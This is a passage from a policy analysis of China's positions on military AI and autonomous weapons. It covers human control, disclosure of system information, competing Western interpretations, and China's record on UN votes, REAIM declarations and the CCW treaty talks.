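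None of the functions involves firing a weapon, so this is an analysis tool and possibly a decision-support system. Its purpose is still uncertain, because the same note about the airfield could serve as a routine warning or as the first step in choosing a runway to bomb.

McFaul and Bresnick do not report who won the contract or whether anyone delivered the system, so the system counts only as a plan. They also do not say how often the software is allowed to mistranslate a message or mistake a decoy for an aircraft, or whether the unit would test it for such errors. It is also unclear whether an analyst must check each draft before it reaches a commander, or whether the commander could look at the original images. A promise of human control means little for this system unless those last two points are known.

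### A checklist for system transparency

The table lists six kinds of information that other governments would need about a system like this one or an armed drone. "None cited" means that no such publication appears in China's main policy documents on military AI or in the RAND and CSET studies. China may still have published one. The RAND researchers were looking for PLA views on using AI and the CSET researchers for procurement documents, and neither team set out to find legal reviews or accident reports.

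| Information | Official Chinese publication? | Closest material |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Partly | Procurement notices describe systems the PLA wants, and state media describe warehouse software and a drone swarm trial. |
| Human role | In general terms only | Policy documents promise human control but do not say who decides what in any particular system. |
| Test results | None cited | Some procurement notices state the performance required, and researchers publish small evaluations of their own. |
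| Legal review of new weapons | None cited | China asks all states to ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law. |
| Rules of use | None cited | Policy documents contain principles. |
| Incidents | None cited | None. |

The evidence of a real gap in disclosure is somewhat stronger for rules of use than for incidents. Bresnick stated in June 2024 that the PLA had not released official guidance on intelligentized warfare, but it is not known whether there have been any incidents to report.

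## How Western analysts read the statements

Western analysts mostly agree that China promises human control in general terms and publishes little about how that control works in any PLA system. They disagree about why China makes these promises and whether other governments can build on them.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics think China keeps its wording vague on purpose, to put pressure on rivals while leaving the PLA free to build what it likes. An early version of this view appeared two weeks after the 2021 position paper, when The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and complained that it did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That goes too far, because China did ask for "relevant" weapon systems to be under human control, but a state could build many autonomous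 weapons and still claim to be following the paper.

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, makes a more careful case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He notes that China's 2022 proposal would ban only weapons with all five characteristics it lists. Other weapons would need only "appropriate" human involvement, which he thinks is closer to supervising a machine than to approving each attack. China also supports a treaty only after states agree on definitions and scope, but if Mako is right, its own narrow definition helps prolong their disagreement.

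China could sincerely say that humans control its military AI while building forces that can act with considerable independence. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised the position paper alongside recent PLA writing. According to one PLA Daily article, machines would take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans would keep responsibility for planning, final decisions and "top-level control". According to another article, on a PLA website, drones used at sea should be able to act independently if they lose contact with other forces.

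The pressure on rivals is easier to see. When Li Song presented the position paper, he asked "especially great powers" to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. Restraint by the leading countries helps a country that is behind. Megha Pardhi, an analyst quoted by The Next Web, thought China was probably talking about regulation because it feared it could not catch up or lacked confidence in its capabilities. If so, China would probably lose interest in restraint as it catches up. Consistent with this, its 2025 documents on military AI leave out the request for self-restraint.

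The claim that China's wording is deliberately vague is weakly supported. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that China's policy on autonomous weapons was "ambiguous" and left China free to field them if the technology matured. This describes the effect of the wording but does not show that anyone planned it. Diplomats often choose vague language because many governments have to accept it, and Mako himself notes that the consensus rule in Geneva weakens ambitious proposals. He also writes that China insists on "meaningful human control", a phrase China rejected as too vague in 2016, which makes China's promise sound more definite than it is.

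### The sympathetic reading

Other analysts think that the statements reflect real worry about escalation and loss of control, and that negotiators can use it. The best evidence comes from Chinese specialists writing for each other. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on how AI will affect warfare. Most of the specialists who raised concerns worked for the PLA or the defence industry. In almost every article that discussed AI and escalation, the writers argued that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control.

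The articles describe several ways this could happen. Faster operations leave commanders less time to think, and a machine with delegated authority may take a step that its own side did not intend. Systems whose reasoning nobody can explain may behave unexpectedly, including in nuclear command and control. Some authors also fear that competition will lead countries to field systems before testing them properly.

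These worries conflict with older Chinese military theory. Chinese strategists have held that China can control a crisis and gain from it, and official PLA guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a possible way to achieve political goals. The writers Bresnick reviewed were therefore not just repeating doctrine, which makes it more likely that they meant what they wrote.

Bresnick acknowledges that the articles are not official PLA guidance and show the views of only some Chinese experts, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises. He does not explain in the essay how he chose the articles or say how many discussed escalation, so "almost every" could refer to a small number. The RAND study, which covered a broader range of writing, found little about escalation. Both findings could be true if only a minority of specialists worries about it.

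An earlier CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, also found fears about stability. It covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. CSET chose such articles partly because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", meaning promises that are easy to make. These writers most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

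However, much of their concern was about American AI, which they worried could overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave China less time to respond to an attack. One of their main examples was a US anti-ship missile. An official who shares this fear has a sincere reason to warn about military AI and a strategic reason to ask the United States to slow down, so the sceptical and sympathetic readings can both be true of the same statement.

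*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The paper collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and most concern AI in general. One of the more relevant is from Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also said that the international community should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". This language is stronger than anything in China's 2025 documents on military AI.

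Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to want human control of AI. Stokes expected them to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions because the technology was immature and because they insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons. This makes the promise of human control more believable at the top of the chain of command. It is weaker evidence of human control over a drone attacking a lorry, because leaders can keep their authority over the war without having a soldier approve each strike.

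### Whether the wording binds China

None of the promises is legally binding, so the dispute is about their political force. Those who want to build on them can point to language that China and other states have accepted. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count human responsibility for the use of weapons among the principles on which the CCW expert group has reached consensus. In September 2026 the group also adopted by consensus a report with possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. China could have blocked the report but did not, so other governments can now hold it to a shared text as well as to its own speeches.

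In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature". It is hard to say when China would have to acknowledge that the conditions had been met.

The debate over the word "lethal" is a better guide to how Chinese diplomats treat wording. In 2025 most states in the expert group wanted to drop the word from the description of autonomous weapons because they feared a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects, such as a drone that hunts for radar stations. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, arguing that it appears in the group's mandate. Diplomats who defend "lethal" for its effect on scope presumably know how much the undefined word "relevant" leaves open.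 That supports the sceptics, though it applies equally to the American and Israeli diplomats who defended the word.

China's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. This is much clearer than a promise about "relevant weapon systems" because it applies to one identifiable decision. But it does not cover software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, and it gives neither country a way to check whether the other is complying.

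### Whether China is unusually secretive

The United States has published much more policy on military AI than China has. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, public since 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets testing requirements and names the senior officials who must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The Next Web was therefore wrong to write in 2021 that neither country had any rules on such weapons. China has published no comparable internal rules.

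The 2023 US directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, and its term "appropriate" is about as flexible as China's "relevant". It also allows a waiver of the senior review for urgent military need. In June 2026 the United States ordered another revision, so the 2023 wording may no longer be a reliable guide to American policy.

The difference is smaller for particular systems. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the outcome of a review, and outsiders generally cannot learn which weapons officials have approved or how often the software makes mistakes. Anyone filling in the previous section's checklist for a US targeting system would leave much of it blank. Mako writes that China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, but that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

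The public can learn about US forces from congressional hearings, government auditors' reports on weapons programmes, and companies' public disputes with the Pentagon. Press reports, for example, revealed the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI. A Chinese company would find it much harder to air such a disagreement with the PLA. Stokes described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy" and said information about fielded systems was sparse. On this evidence, China is more secretive than the United States, most clearly about its rules, but it is not unusual in hiding how its weapons perform.

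China does not oppose every UN text on transparency. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted without a vote a resolution on information about military matters, including military spending (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). A month later China did not vote against a resolution on transparency in outer space, though the United States did. A government's position on a general resolution reveals little about how much it actually publishes.

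### Whether disclosure would make others safer

Stokes thought that Chinese secrecy could lead to "strategic surprise" if the PLA made a breakthrough that nobody outside China had expected. More information might let rivals prepare for the capabilities China has rather than for the worst case.

The CSET study found that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections, and often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up China's own work. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But the United States is the more open of the two countries, so publishing information is not enough if readers on the other side miss it or don't believe it.

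Disclosure carries dangers besides decoys. Chinese authors in the same study worried about adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misread them. Disclosing even a safety rule can help an enemy. If China announced that its drones break off an attack when they lose contact with their operators, an opponent would know that jamming the radio link was enough to stop them.

In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) argues that more openness about China's nuclear weapons would not necessarily be good news, because giving up secrecy might mean China was moving away from a defensive posture. He also suggests that China may become more willing to take voluntary steps to reduce risk as it grows more confident that its arsenal would survive an attack. His first argument applies only partly to AI, because hiding who may approve a drone strike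 does not give the protection that hiding a missile's location does.

The choice of which facts to disclose therefore matters most. If a state said which decisions always require a human, and of what rank, it would usually reveal less than if it published test results, and it would still help a rival judge whether an incident was a deliberate attack or a malfunction. It may be too late to ask for this information during a crisis. Bresnick notes that China cut off communication channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not answer the US defence secretary's calls during the spy balloon incident in 2023. He recommends discussing military AI in official and unofficial meetings before the next crisis, and thinks that exchanging information is more realistic in the short term than a binding agreement.

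### China's record on declarations, votes and treaty talks

| Date | Text | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the first REAIM summit | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US political declaration on responsible military use of AI | Did not join |
| September 2024 | Blueprint from the second REAIM summit | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear use | Agreed |
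| December 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Did not oppose |
| February 2026 | Declaration from the third REAIM summit | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | CCW decision to continue talks until 2028 | Did not block |

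Fear of disclosure does not explain this record well. The US political declaration asks participating states to release "appropriate" information about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate, so China could have joined and published very little. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists China as abstaining on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained again in 2025, when the UN General Assembly called for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged further exchanges. Neither request would have required China to reveal anything about a weapon.

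China's choices in late 2024 suggest that the setting matters more to it than the content. In September it declined to endorse the blueprint from the second REAIM summit, which about sixty countries endorsed and which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November it agreed to much the same principle with Biden. This fits China's general objection to rules that groups of states write outside the UN, but this is an inference, not the government's stated reason. It also doesn't explain why China endorsed the first REAIM text or why it has abstained on autonomous weapons inside the UN. In February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign the REAIM declaration, which only 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

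China has been less obstructive at the UN than Russia or, recently, the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that 167 states supported the 2025 resolution on military AI. China is not among the five states listed as opposing it or the five listed as abstaining, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Russia had objected in committee that the text promoted "an exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, but China evidently did not consider this a sufficient reason to oppose the resolution.

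The UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, only China did not vote against the resolution. China may have abstained, but the UN does not name the 44 states that did. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, singled out Russia and the United States as the notable opponents of that year's two resolutions on military AI.

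The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed the 2025 one, so China now looks more cooperative partly because American policy has changed. Support from other countries has barely changed, with 164 in favour in 2025 and 163 in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. China's 2026 vote is unconfirmed.

The CCW review conference of November 2026 was the best recent test of China's support for a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the members agreed only to continue work on a possible accord until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but it does not mention China. Mako had predicted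 in March that the talks would bring only small changes to the text. He was broadly right about the outcome, but the resistance he expected from China did not draw public blame.

China did little to bring about a different result. It was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, or the 42 that said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards them. A sceptic would say China let others take the blame for an outcome that suited it, while a sympathetic analyst would say it kept the talks going and didn't obstruct them. As long as Russia and the United States refuse to negotiate, China can support a treaty in principle without having to show which terms it would accept.
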